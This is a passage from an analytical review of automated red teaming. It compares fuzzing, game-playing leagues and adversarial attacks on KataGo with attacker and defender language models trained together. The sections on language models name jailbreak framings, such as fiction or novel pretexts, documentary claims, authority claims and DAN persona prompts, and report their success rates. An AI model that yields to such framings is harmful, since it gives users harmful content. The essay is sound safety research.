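Even if new failures remain, finding them may eventually take too many resources. The best data on this come from software fuzzing. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent testing almost 300 open-source programs with two popular fuzzers. They tested each program 20 times in one set of 25 programs that all had at least one known vulnerability.

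They estimated the effect of extra machines by rescaling the times in their recordings. If one machine had found a bug after 60 minutes, they assumed that two would have found it after 30. This ignores the overhead of coordinating machines, so discovery would take more computing than they estimated.

Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities. If going from one machine to two finds one more, finding another takes four machines, and the next takes eight. A straight-line fit against the number of doublings explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the number of vulnerabilities found. Extra machines helped much more with finding the same vulnerabilities faster. A set that took one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes to expose would take 512 machines less than a minute.

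Böhme and Falk explain this with a simple model. If there are S kinds of bug, and a random input has probability pᵢ of triggering kind i, the expected number of kinds found after n inputs is

S(n) = [1 − (1 − p₁)ⁿ] + [1 − (1 − p₂)ⁿ] + … + [1 − (1 − p_S)ⁿ].

Each term is the chance of having found one failure mode at least once. The number of attacks needed to find new failure modes depends on how unequal their probabilities are. In an invented example, Defender A has a long series of failure modes. The most common appears once in 1,000 attacks, and each of the others is half as common as the one before. Defender B has 12 failure modes, each of which appears once in 40,000 attacks.

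| Attacks sent | Expected failure modes found in A | Expected failure modes found in B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 20,000 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 40,000 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| 80,000 | 7.7 | 10.4 |
| 160,000 | 8.7 | 11.8 |
| 320,000 | 9.7 | 12.0 |

For defender A, finding each new failure mode takes as much effort as the whole search so far, while for defender B, discoveries come quickly and then stop. Böhme and Falk say their exponential law requires a few common kinds of bug and many rare ones, and does not hold when all kinds are equally likely.

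Not all real programs followed the law closely. On Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code than eight. On libxml2, which reads structured documents, code coverage unexpectedly accelerated, and a three-month run showed two phases of steady growth. A search that has slowed may therefore be about to reach a new part of the program.

The formula isn't specific to software, so it should also describe a frozen attacker that sends random prompts to a frozen defender, as long as each failure mode has a fixed chance of appearing. Whether the number of prompts needed to find each new failure mode rises exponentially depends on how common the defender's different failure modes are. Böhme and Falk's data cannot show whether this happens with AI models.

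Training the attacker also changes how likely each failure is to appear. Mode collapse makes neglected failures even less likely, whereas an archive could make them more likely. Retraining the defender may remove its common failures and leave the rare ones, so finding the next one would take more searching.

The two kinds of search also differ greatly in scale. For their largest set of programs, Böhme and Falk chose only those that could process more than 1,000 inputs per second, or over 21 million in six hours. Tava's three co-training runs produced a total of 110,592 training attacks. Red teaming may therefore still be in the early stage, when common failures are easy to find, although each attack takes far more computation than one fuzzing input.

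The strongest reply is that better search methods can reduce the effort needed to find new failures. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their results, several said that smarter ways to alter inputs would help more than extra machines, and one expected them to reduce the effort by orders of magnitude. Böhme and Falk agree. In their small experiment, 32 fuzzers that immediately shared useful inputs covered far more code than 32 that worked separately. The effort required still grew exponentially, but each doubling produced more discoveries. A shared archive might help attackers in the same way.

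A more capable attacker could also start a new curve. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, the security company AISLE argues that each advance in AI makes previously undiscoverable bugs discoverable and exposes a new set of harder ones. It accepts that the number of bugs is finite but thinks current tools are nowhere near finding them all. On this view, a particular search runs out of new bugs, but the wider effort continues because people keep supplying better tools.

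### What people still contribute

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe such an effort by their own team, Microsoft's red team. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. It had moved from fully manual testing to testing supported by PyRIT, its open-source tool for generating attacks, running them and scoring the replies. Automation let the team cover more risks and estimate how often a failure occurs, which matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

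The team still relied on people to decide which risks mattered, design attacks on whole systems and define new kinds of harm. One reason is that the seriousness of a mistake depends on context. The same language model's mistake can be trivial when it helps someone write a story and serious when it summarises a patient's medical records. People were also needed because some failures involve no attack. Team members posed as distressed users in conversations with the model, and worked with psychologists, sociologists and medical experts to decide which responses would be harmful. Tava, who also works at Microsoft, repeated in 2026 that human judgement is an essential part of red teaming, while studying how to automate the attacker.

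This experience supports the sceptics' doubts about closed tournaments but gives little reason to expect failures to run out. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, because new abilities create new kinds of harm and fixes can introduce new risks. They aim to make attacks more expensive through repeated rounds of testing and repair.

Some failures in AI products lie outside the model. One product that used AI to process videos relied on an outdated video component, and an attacker could have used a specially made file to gain access to internal resources. A tournament that tested only the model's replies to prompts would have missed this, however long it ran.

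## Do contests in games keep producing new strategies?

Games have exact scores, so it is easier to tell in games than in red teaming whether leagues and evolution keep producing new strategies. However, success in a game doesn't show that the same method would work on a chatbot.

A contest can make players stronger, so that they beat more of the opponents they usually meet. It can widen the range of strategies in use. It can also remove exploits, so that even an opponent trained to beat a particular player can't do so reliably. A system can achieve one of these without the others. Strength, for example, doesn't require a league. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned an online strategy game by self-play, without a population of rivals, and held the top of the public ladder during a two-month trial. Its rank shows that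 it was strong, but not how many strategies it had or whether someone could train an opponent to beat it.

### Digital Red Queen

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, small programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash one another. They take turns executing one instruction each. Code and data sit in the same memory, so a program can overwrite its opponents. Some programs scatter instructions that crash any program that runs them, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for opponents before attacking.

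In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and revise such programs. The programs still running at each moment split that moment's points equally, so a program earns points by surviving and earns more by destroying its opponents. In a two-program battle worth 2 points, a program that crashes its opponent halfway through scores 1.5 and the opponent 0.5.

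They began with a single round. For each of 294 programs written by people, a separate search evolved a new program to beat it.

| Programs tested | Result against the 294 human programs |
|---|---|
| One program written without any search (average) | Beat 1.7% |
| All the evolved programs, taken together | Beat 89.1%, and beat or tied 96.3% |
| One evolved program (average) | Beat or tied 27.9% |

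The 96.3% figure is the share of human programs that at least one evolved program beat or tied. For each human program, one of the evolved programs had trained against that program, so the figure mostly shows that a search with a fixed target usually succeeds. The 27.9% figure shows how little each result carried over to other opponents.

Kumar and colleagues then ran contests with many rounds, starting from each of 96 human-written programs. The first round evolved a program to beat the human one, and each later round evolved a program to beat its predecessors together in one battle. Within each round, the search used MAP-Elites, with a grid based on how many parallel processes a program started and how much memory it used. When they reduced the grid to a single cell, so that only the best program survived, the search did worse, especially in later rounds. This supports the claim that an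 archive helps find strong solutions, at least when a language model rewrites the code.

To measure progress, Kumar and colleagues tested the winners against 317 programs written by humans. Over the rounds, the winners beat or tied a growing share of these programs, and one of the best beat 80% on its own. But winners from different runs also came to behave more alike, as measured by each program's scores against all the human opponents. Their code did not become more alike, according to a comparison of text embeddings. The researchers compare this convergence in behaviour to insects and mammals evolving eyes independently.

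The convergence was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs. Some of it may come from the measure, since programs that beat nearly everyone will have similar scores whatever methods they use. Even so, the contest was pushing separate runs towards one general-purpose way of playing. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) notes that self-play looks for the most robust solutions, not for all the ways to beat a given opponent. A red team usually wants all those ways, so the 294 narrow specialists are closer to its needs than a single program that does well against everyone. However, those specialists came from 294 searches, each with a different target, and people supplied all the targets.

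### Why a long history slows change

Kumar and colleagues also varied how many past winners each new program had to face. Runs with ten past winners had 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than runs with one. This is direct evidence for a main claim about leagues, that playing old opponents reduces cycling.

But a growing history also makes the problem change more slowly. In round 2, the newest program is one of two opponents, so it can strongly affect which strategies do well. In round 10, it is one of ten, and a strategy that already handles the other nine needs little revision. The winners' behaviour did change less from round to round as the runs went on. It had not stopped changing, and if the fitted trend continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

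Training against only recent opponents keeps the competition changing, but makes agents more likely to cycle through the same strategies. AlphaStar's weighted choice of opponents reduces this trade-off, but only if some part of the league keeps producing new exploits.

### A copied league that lost its variety

Contests in games may stop producing new strategies even while the agents keep improving. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at the Chinese company Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's league on a smaller scale, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all playing Zerg, one of the three StarCraft races. The agents kept getting stronger, but within five days almost all of them were building the same five kinds of unit, and other kinds were gradually disappearing. An earlier version of the system had run for 20 days with much the same result.

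They attribute this partly to a lack of computing power. AlphaStar's league processed training data about 50 times faster, although it also had more races and maps to learn. After each restart, an exploiter has to catch up with a main agent that has kept training. Giving each exploiter as much training as AlphaStar's received would have taken more than ten days per restart. With less training, the exploiters were too weak to find the main agent's flaws, and they fell further behind as it improved.

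Games between two Zerg players may also offer fewer useful strategies. Han and colleagues looked at AlphaStar's published games against people and found that its Zerg agent, though very strong, used only four kinds of unit against other Zerg players. They point out that the best way to play may not require more variety.

Their remedy was to give the exploiters different starting points and more time:

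- They trained six versions of the imitation agent, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy. Some exploiters restarted from these versions.
- Other exploiters continued from an earlier exploiter instead of starting again. One type continued from whichever had the best record against the main agent. Another chose one that won 20% to 50% of its games, so that it was slightly weaker than the main agent but still a useful opponent.
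- Hand-written rules taught the main agent a few responses that it would rarely discover by chance, such as preparing the right defence after seeing signs of an air attack.

The new league used many more kinds of unit, and its main agent chose different armies against different opponents. After 25 to 33 days of training, the agent won nine of ten games against two players from the Master league, the level just below Grandmaster. The team changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which change restored the variety. The starting points and rules came from people. The league preserved and improved strategies that people already used, which is a weaker result than inventing new ones.

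The main agent still had odd weaknesses. During one period of training, it built defences against aircraft whenever an opponent walled off its base, even if it had seen no aircraft. A strong exploiter in the league was using a wall followed by a quick air attack, and the main agent had learned to respond to the wall alone. An opponent could have built the same wall just to make the main agent waste resources.

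### Exploiters with assigned strategies

Another group at Tencent found a similar decline in exploiters. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Protoss, another of the races, and their exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. Huang and colleagues suspected that the exploiters were searching too large a space of strategies without guidance, though in the original league such a decline could have meant that the main agent had few weaknesses left.

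In their own system, ROA-Star, they took 193 descriptions of strategies from human games, each listing the order in which a player had constructed buildings and units. Most exploiters received one of these as an assignment and kept it until their next restart. There were two kinds of assignment:

- Some exploiters received a strategy with which the main agent already won often. They started as copies of the main agent and improved the details of that strategy, to find weaknesses in how the main agent handled its units.
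- Others received a strategy that the main agent had failed to carry out properly, which meant that the league had hardly explored it. They started from the imitation agent and earned a reward for each correct step, up to the first mistake.

One exploiter in five still had no assignment. ROA-Star also trained its agents to predict what the opponent was building out of sight and rewarded them for scouting. After both leagues had trained for ten days with the same computing power, Huang and colleagues tested each league's main agent against all the players from both leagues.

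| | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate of the main agent | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against its most difficult opponent | 1% | 44% |
| Variety of the exploiters' armies and technologies (higher is more varied) | 0.002 | 0.229 |

The copy of AlphaStar won 70% of its games on average but almost never beat one particular opponent, so an average can hide an exploit that works nearly every time. Part of ROA-Star's advantage came from scouting and prediction, but in shorter tests the assignments helped by themselves. Even randomly chosen assignments made the main agent more robust, and targeted ones worked better. So at least some of the weaknesses had been there all along, and the unguided exploiters had failed to find them.

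The original AlphaStar had a similar problem. In its published games on Battle.net, Grandmaster players easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, an early attack in which a player builds gun towers near the enemy's base. Huang and colleagues say it rarely scouted well enough to notice such plans. It still ranked highly because most opponents did not play this way.

Huang and colleagues also had three professional players face ROA-Star 20 times each, with breaks to study recordings of earlier games. ROA-Star led at first, but its win rate fell as the professionals learned its habits and tried other strategies. It finished with 10, 12 and 10 wins against the three players. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could keep beating it. The downward trend makes that conclusion uncertain, because 20 games may have been too few for a professional to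 find and perfect such a strategy.

ROA-Star suggests giving red-team attackers different assignments, particularly ones that earlier attackers neglected. This should make their strategies narrow more slowly, but ROA-Star drew its assignments from a list of things people had already done. Attackers given a similar list could still miss kinds of failure that are not on it.

### The Go program that loses to weak players

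A stronger StarCraft agent might have no serious weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, is a good test of that idea because it plays far better than any human. It learned by self-play and chooses its moves by looking ahead. Researchers measure this look-ahead in visits, and more visits make the program stronger.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started from a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. To make learning possible, the researchers began with older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

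The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

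A new adversary trained against the repaired program found a different weakness. It induced KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 95.7% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is superhuman. Against the original KataGo, it still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

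Both adversaries that beat KataGo lose to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so the results form a cycle. According to the spinning-top theory of Czarnecki and colleagues, such cycles should be rare among very strong players. The theory may still describe the players that people or self-play normally produce. A test on a sample of those players would be unlikely to include one trained to exploit a single opponent.

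The attack also shows that self-play can leave a large weakness unfixed for years. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of either attack. One of them, an expert Go player, later learned the cyclic attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Other people used it against several other strong Go programs.

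### What each defence stopped

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

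Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and retraining KataGo. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge large rings.

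Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, later tried a network that combines both types.

| Defence | What it stopped | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against passing early | The passing trick, which won 0 of 1,000 games | The cyclic attack, which won 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits |
| Self-play from positions with rings | The original cyclic adversary | A new cyclic adversary, which won 56% at 65,536 visits against the May 2024 version; the "gift" attack, which won 91% at 512 visits against the December 2023 version |
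| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Almost every attack by the adversaries from earlier rounds | The last adversary, which won 42% at 65,536 visits; a newly started one, which won 81% at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer network | Most attacks by the original adversary, which won 2.5% at 512 visits | An adversary trained further against it, which won 78% at 65,536 visits |
| Combined network | About two-thirds of the original adversary's wins from 24 set openings, with its win rate falling from 70% to 24% | The other third; Ju and colleagues did not report a test with a newly trained adversary |

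The defences worked well against attacks that could not adapt, as Samvelyan's retraining did against stored prompts. New attacks also took more compute and were often less reliable when KataGo looked further ahead. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a cyclic adversary beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536. None of the three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested stopped an adversary that could train against it. The combined network's result is hard to compare with theirs, because a test against a fixed adversary doesn't show whether a new one would succeed.

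### One weakness or many?

In the nine rounds of attack and retraining, each new defender could usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and adversaries could usually beat earlier defenders, so the contest did not simply cycle. Tseng and colleagues think the defenders remembered old attacks because their training data still included games from every round. A chart of wins would show two improving sides, but not that all nine adversaries attacked rings. The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, but a person who understood one version could defend against the others about as easily.

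In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that ring positions can vary in an enormous number of ways. They are rare in self-play, so KataGo has too little experience to judge them well, and its knowledge of ordinary fights between groups of stones doesn't carry over. An adversary will probably find one or two of the resulting flaws and concentrate on them without discovering the many others. This is mode collapse in a game with a perfect judge, so a better judge would not be enough to prevent it in red teaming.

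It is also unclear how many failure modes these attacks represent. The ring attacks look like many separate weaknesses if we count them by what a repair fixes, because training on some of them left others open. A person would see them as one weakness with a simple explanation. A discovery curve could therefore rise steadily or stay flat over the nine rounds, depending on which definition the researchers had chosen in advance.

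The gift attack is easier to count as a separate weakness. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then can't capture back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. According to the developer, this is a blind spot only two or three moves deep, and the network ignores the rule in these positions. The passing trick, the cyclic attack and the gift attack are three clearly different weaknesses found in about two years. Between these discoveries, people intervened by writing a rule, adding training positions and starting new adversaries.

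Restarting training from an earlier point may have helped produce new strategies. Tseng and colleagues wanted the gift adversary to explore, so they trained it from an early version of the cyclic adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings. They used the same starting point against the defender from the nine rounds, and that adversary learned to attack rings anyway. Resets, which AlphaStar's league also used for its exploiters, gave the search another chance to find a new strategy but did not guarantee one.

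### Would a league have protected KataGo?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. An agent that faces only an equally strong opponent that evaluates positions the same way has little incentive to explore positions that both misjudge. They suggest that PSRO, which adds new best responses to a population of opponents, might find strategies such as the cyclic attack and train the weakness away. They did not test this on Go. PSRO could need a lot of computation, because finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defences over the nine rounds.

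*Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a thesis, provides more direct evidence by comparing several ways of training agents for the fighting game Street Fighter. To measure how exploitable an agent was, the researcher froze it and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. Agents from league training and PSRO were generally harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but the new opponents still found weaknesses in them. The researcher concludes that current methods struggle to learn strategies that no opponent can exploit.

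Leagues seem to reduce exploits without eliminating them, so a red team that trains a new attacker against a league's final defender may still find failures the league missed.

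## Do attacks on language models stay varied as the attacker learns?

The Go adversaries that trained against KataGo mostly kept attacking rings. Experiments on language models have had mixed results on whether attacks narrow in this way when one attacker and one defender learn together. One group reports that a learning defender keeps attacks varied, while two other studies found that attacks narrowed anyway. These results conflict partly because the studies used different measures and baselines.

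### Self-RedTeam

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. Each game has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a request, which is equally likely to be harmful or harmless.
2. It rewrites the request. A harmful request should become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should look suspicious while remaining harmless.
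3. The defender answers the rewritten request.
4. A judge decides whether the rewritten request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.

Each player first reasons in text that the other never sees. The defender also practises on requests that the attacker has not rewritten. Training in either role updates the same weights.

The defender gains an amount *h* for a harmless answer and loses *h* for a harmful one. It also gains or loses an amount *r*, depending on whether it was right to refuse.

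| Rewritten request | Defender's answer | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | *h* + *r* |
| Harmful | Harmless answer that is not a refusal | *h* − *r* |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −*h* − *r* |
| Harmless | Harmless answer that is not a refusal | *h* + *r* |
| Harmless | Refusal | *h* − *r* |

The attacker receives the opposite of this reward, plus smaller rewards for using the right format and for not changing whether the request is harmful. None of these directly rewards variety.

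### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. The theorem uses a simplified game in which an unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could send only that prompt, which would give the defender an average of −1. At equilibrium the attacker is already doing as well as it can, so the defender's average would have to be −1 there too. But the defender could do better by refusing everything, which scores at least 0, so the players would not be at equilibrium.

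This guarantee holds only if the players reach an exact equilibrium, which may never happen in training. The judge must also be correct, because the theorem counts any answer the judge rates safe as safe. Finally, refusing must never score below 0.

The last condition is a problem when the theorem is extended to the full game. The proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, but Liu and colleagues allow only defenders that follow the rule against refusing harmless requests. The proof would need a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses all harmful requests and safely answers all harmless ones.

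*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) objects that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. Suppose the equilibrium attacker never sends a certain prompt. The defender gives that prompt an excellent answer nine times in ten, scoring 1, and a harmful answer the other time, scoring −1, for an average of 0.8. If another prompt already holds the defender's average to 0.8 or less, the attacker has no reason to switch to this one, but a real user might still send it.

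MAGIC uses a stricter equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a safe refusal is always available, all of the defender's responses at this equilibrium are safe. The result still depends on the judge, and Wen and colleagues say that computing such an equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models. They also train the attacker and defender as separate models, because they think opposing goals pull shared weights in conflicting directions.

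Neither theorem implies that attacks will stay varied, and as with PSRO, a search that reached equilibrium would have little left to discover.

### What the 17.8% compares

Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more varied, measured by sentence embeddings, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. That attacker drifted towards a few topics, such as disinformation campaigns, even when the original request was about something else.

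But self-play raised variety by only 4.1% over the untrained model, from 0.832 to 0.866 on Liu and colleagues' scale. Most of the 17.8% gap therefore seems to come from the other attacker losing variety.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o assign each of about 250 attacks per method to one of 35 known tactics. The most common tactic accounted for 86.3% of attacks against the fixed defender but only 29.8% in self-play. They summarised the mix as an effective number of tactics, 2^*H*, where

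*H* = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and each p is one tactic's share. Five equally common tactics would give exactly 5. Self-play scored 4.6 and training against the fixed defender 1.9. There is no matching figure for the untrained attacker, so it is unclear whether self-play added tactics or only kept more of them.

The untrained model also assigned much lower probability to the self-play attacks than to its own. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of new strategies, but unusual wording would also lower the probability.

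A learning defender alone was not enough to keep attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning from self-play, the attacks became the least varied of all, even though the defender kept learning.

Self-play did produce a stronger defender. One 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 74.2% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a public test set. Self-RedTeam training reduced this to 37.2%, while similar training on a fixed set of attacks reduced it to 50.5%.

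### AdvGRPO

*Learning to Attack and Defend* describes AdvGRPO, which trains separate attacker and defender models, switching between them every ten steps. The attacker first trains alone, because an untrained attacker loses too often to give the defender useful practice. The method uses GRPO, the same form of reinforcement learning that Tava's experiments use.

Training raised the largest attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 on a set of test requests from 23% to 79% with a single message, and from 59% to 90% with conversations of up to five turns. With several turns, the trained attacker also succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against three models it had not trained against.

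However, the attacks narrowed to a few framings, most often a request for help with a thriller or crime novel. The researchers report this narrowing in co-training, but their detailed measurements come from attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1. They tried two remedies that act on token entropy, a measure of the attacker's uncertainty about which word fragment (token) to write next. One rewarded higher entropy in the attacker's first five tokens, and the other rebalanced each training update to keep average entropy steady.

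| Training method | Token entropy | Attack success rate | Embedding distance between attacks on the same request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.02 | 83.9% | 0.30 |
| Reward for uncertainty | 1.60 | 73.4% | 0.34 |
| Rebalanced updates | 1.17 | 83.8% | 0.30 |

Neither remedy restored varied strategies. With the reward for uncertainty, the attacker claimed to be working on a documentary, a screenplay or a training course as well as a novel. These all use the same trick of placing a harmful request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. A stronger reward made the text incoherent.

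Token entropy measures variety in word choice, but many wordings can express the same strategy. Suppose an attacker always asks for help with a novel and picks one of eight genres with equal probability. The choice of genre adds three bits of entropy, but the attacker still has only one strategy.

The setup may have encouraged the narrowing. AdvGRPO gives the attacker instructions that describe a strategy and partly rewards it for following them. The researchers suggest that training with several sets of instructions might increase variety, but they did not test this.

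They also suspect that narrow attacks left the defender poorly prepared for unfamiliar ones. The table shows how often defenders gave harmful answers on four test sets. All started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. AdvGame is another co-training method with separate models, and DAN is a collection of prompts that tell a model to adopt an unrestricted persona.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN |
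|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 23.7% | 85.9% | 39.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 22.0% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGRPO, smaller attacker | 8.1% | 2.0% | 31.7% | 25.7% |
| AdvGRPO, larger attacker | 4.7% | 1.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% |

AdvGRPO came close to AdvGame on the first two tests but did much worse on the last two. The comparison does not show that narrow attacks were the cause, because the two methods differ in other ways. AdvGame's defender was also more cautious, answering only 81% of the harmless but suspicious-looking questions in one test, while AdvGRPO's defenders answered 94% to 96%.

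The figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame come from the AdvGame paper. Liu and colleagues report different results for Self-RedTeam with the same starting model (48.9% on WildJailbreak and 22.2% on DAN), so small differences in this table are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### Tava's replication

In November 2026, Tava published an attempt to reproduce AdvGRPO's loss of variety. Tava's attacker received no list of strategies, which removes one possible explanation for the narrowing. The main measure was attack diversity retention:

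ADR(*u*) = [d₁(*u*) + d₂(*u*) + … + d_*n*(*u*)] / [d₁(0) + d₂(0) + … + d_*n*(0)]

Here d₁(*u*) is the average embedding distance between attacks on request 1 after *u* attacker updates, and d₁(0) is the same distance before training. Tava sampled eight attacks per request. If the distance falls from 0.2 to 0.1 for one request and from 0.3 to 0.2 for another, the result is (0.1 + 0.2) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6, so the attacks have kept 60% of their original spread.

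Before training, Tava set a standard for calling the attacks less varied. The measure and its whole 95% confidence interval had to be below 0.75, and the attacker had to meet several conditions, including a clear rise in attack success. Each run had three formal checks.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
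| ADR after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Requests on which the first attack succeeded, untrained | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Requests on which the first attack succeeded, after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three runs first met the standard at the last check. Variety initially rose in two of them. In run 1 it reached 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and in run 2 it reached 1.66 after two updates. If Tava had stopped then, those two runs would have looked like evidence that training makes attacks more varied.

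Tava ended the experiment earlier than planned, partly because of the budget. However, the decision came after the latest measurements, in which the whole interval was below 0.75 in all three runs. Stopping at such a point can make a result look more certain than it is, because the measure fluctuates. In run 1, for example, it had recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates.

The decline in variety is more certain than its size. By the end of training, attacks had become less varied on at least 22 of 25 requests in every run. Some of the decline reflects length, because the attacks grew longer and long attacks tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final values were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72.

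The mix of strategies also changed, with fiction and other hypothetical framings rising from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Run 3, however, ended with its successes spread over four main strategies (32%, 30%, 19% and 17%), and its embedding variety still fell about as much as in the other runs. Attacks can therefore become more alike within each strategy even when no single strategy dominates.

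### Where the narrowing begins

In a follow-up paper, Tava looked for the cause by comparing ordinary co-training with two variants, one that froze the defender and one that halved the attacker's learning rate. Tava also reanalysed the three earlier runs.

| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The defender blocks some attacks, leaving fewer that work | Attacks narrowed sooner when the defender was frozen |
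| Some attacks succeed more often than others | Attacks resembling earlier successes kept their advantage, even after defender updates |
| The reward makes successful attacks more common | Successful attacks were less varied than all attacks in each of the 72 earlier updates |
| The program trains on an unrepresentative sample of attacks | The sample closely matched the full set |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow style | With half the learning rate, updates were small but variety still fell to 0.705 |
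| The measure responds to something other than strategy | Length explained part of the decline |

Tava concludes that the second and third causes probably work together, but the study never changed the reward to test this.

Halving the learning rate delayed the narrowing. ADR was still 0.995 after 12 updates but fell to 0.705 by update 24. Each defender update took only about 12 optimisation steps, so a learning defender might have delayed the narrowing for longer with more training.

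### How the studies could disagree

The same experiment could be reported as a gain or a loss in variety, depending on the baseline. After 12 updates in Tava's follow-up, attacks from the co-trained attacker were about 80% more varied than attacks from the one facing a frozen defender, but 11% less varied than before training. By update 24, they were about 6% more varied than the frozen-defender attacks and 45% less varied than before training.

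Embeddings can also measure different kinds of variety. Liu and colleagues seem to have compared attacks across many different requests, while Tava compared attacks for the same request. If an attacker puts 1,000 different requests into one fictional story, the attacks can look varied in the first comparison because their topics differ, but the second comparison would show much more repetition.

The attackers also differed in whether they reasoned privately. Self-RedTeam's attacker planned each attack before writing it, and its attacks were least varied when Liu and colleagues removed this step. Tava's attacker had no separate reasoning step, and neither did the attackers on which the AdvGRPO team tested its entropy remedies.

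The defenders also put different amounts of pressure on the attackers. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's success declined as the defender improved, so it had an incentive to abandon familiar tricks. In Tava's runs, the attacker's success kept rising even against the current defender, so it could continue using what already worked.

The learning algorithms also differ. Tava measured the loss of variety under GRPO, which compares attacks on the same request and directly rewards the more successful ones. Self-RedTeam uses one attack per request and compares rewards across a batch. But Liu and colleagues' attacker still lost variety when it used this algorithm against a fixed defender, so changing the algorithm is probably not enough to keep attacks varied. MAGIC also uses GRPO, and Wen and colleagues report that its attacker learned new combinations of strategies. It was first trained on 20 rewriting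 strategies, each with an explanation of the reasoning behind it.

None of these studies changed all of these factors one at a time, so the evidence cannot show how much each contributes.

### Why the leading attack takes over

A simple model shows how rewarding an attacker only for success can eliminate a strategy that still works. Suppose an attacker has two strategies, fiction and claims of authority, and starts by using each half the time. Fiction succeeds 60% of the time and authority 47%, the rates Tava found late in training for the dominant opening and for all other attacks. After each round, the attacker changes how often it uses each strategy to match that strategy's share of its successes.

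In the first round, 50 attacks of each kind produce an average of 30 successes for fiction and 23.5 for authority. Fiction attacks therefore make up 56% of the next round. The ratio of fiction to authority attacks grows by a factor of 60/47, or about 1.28, every round.

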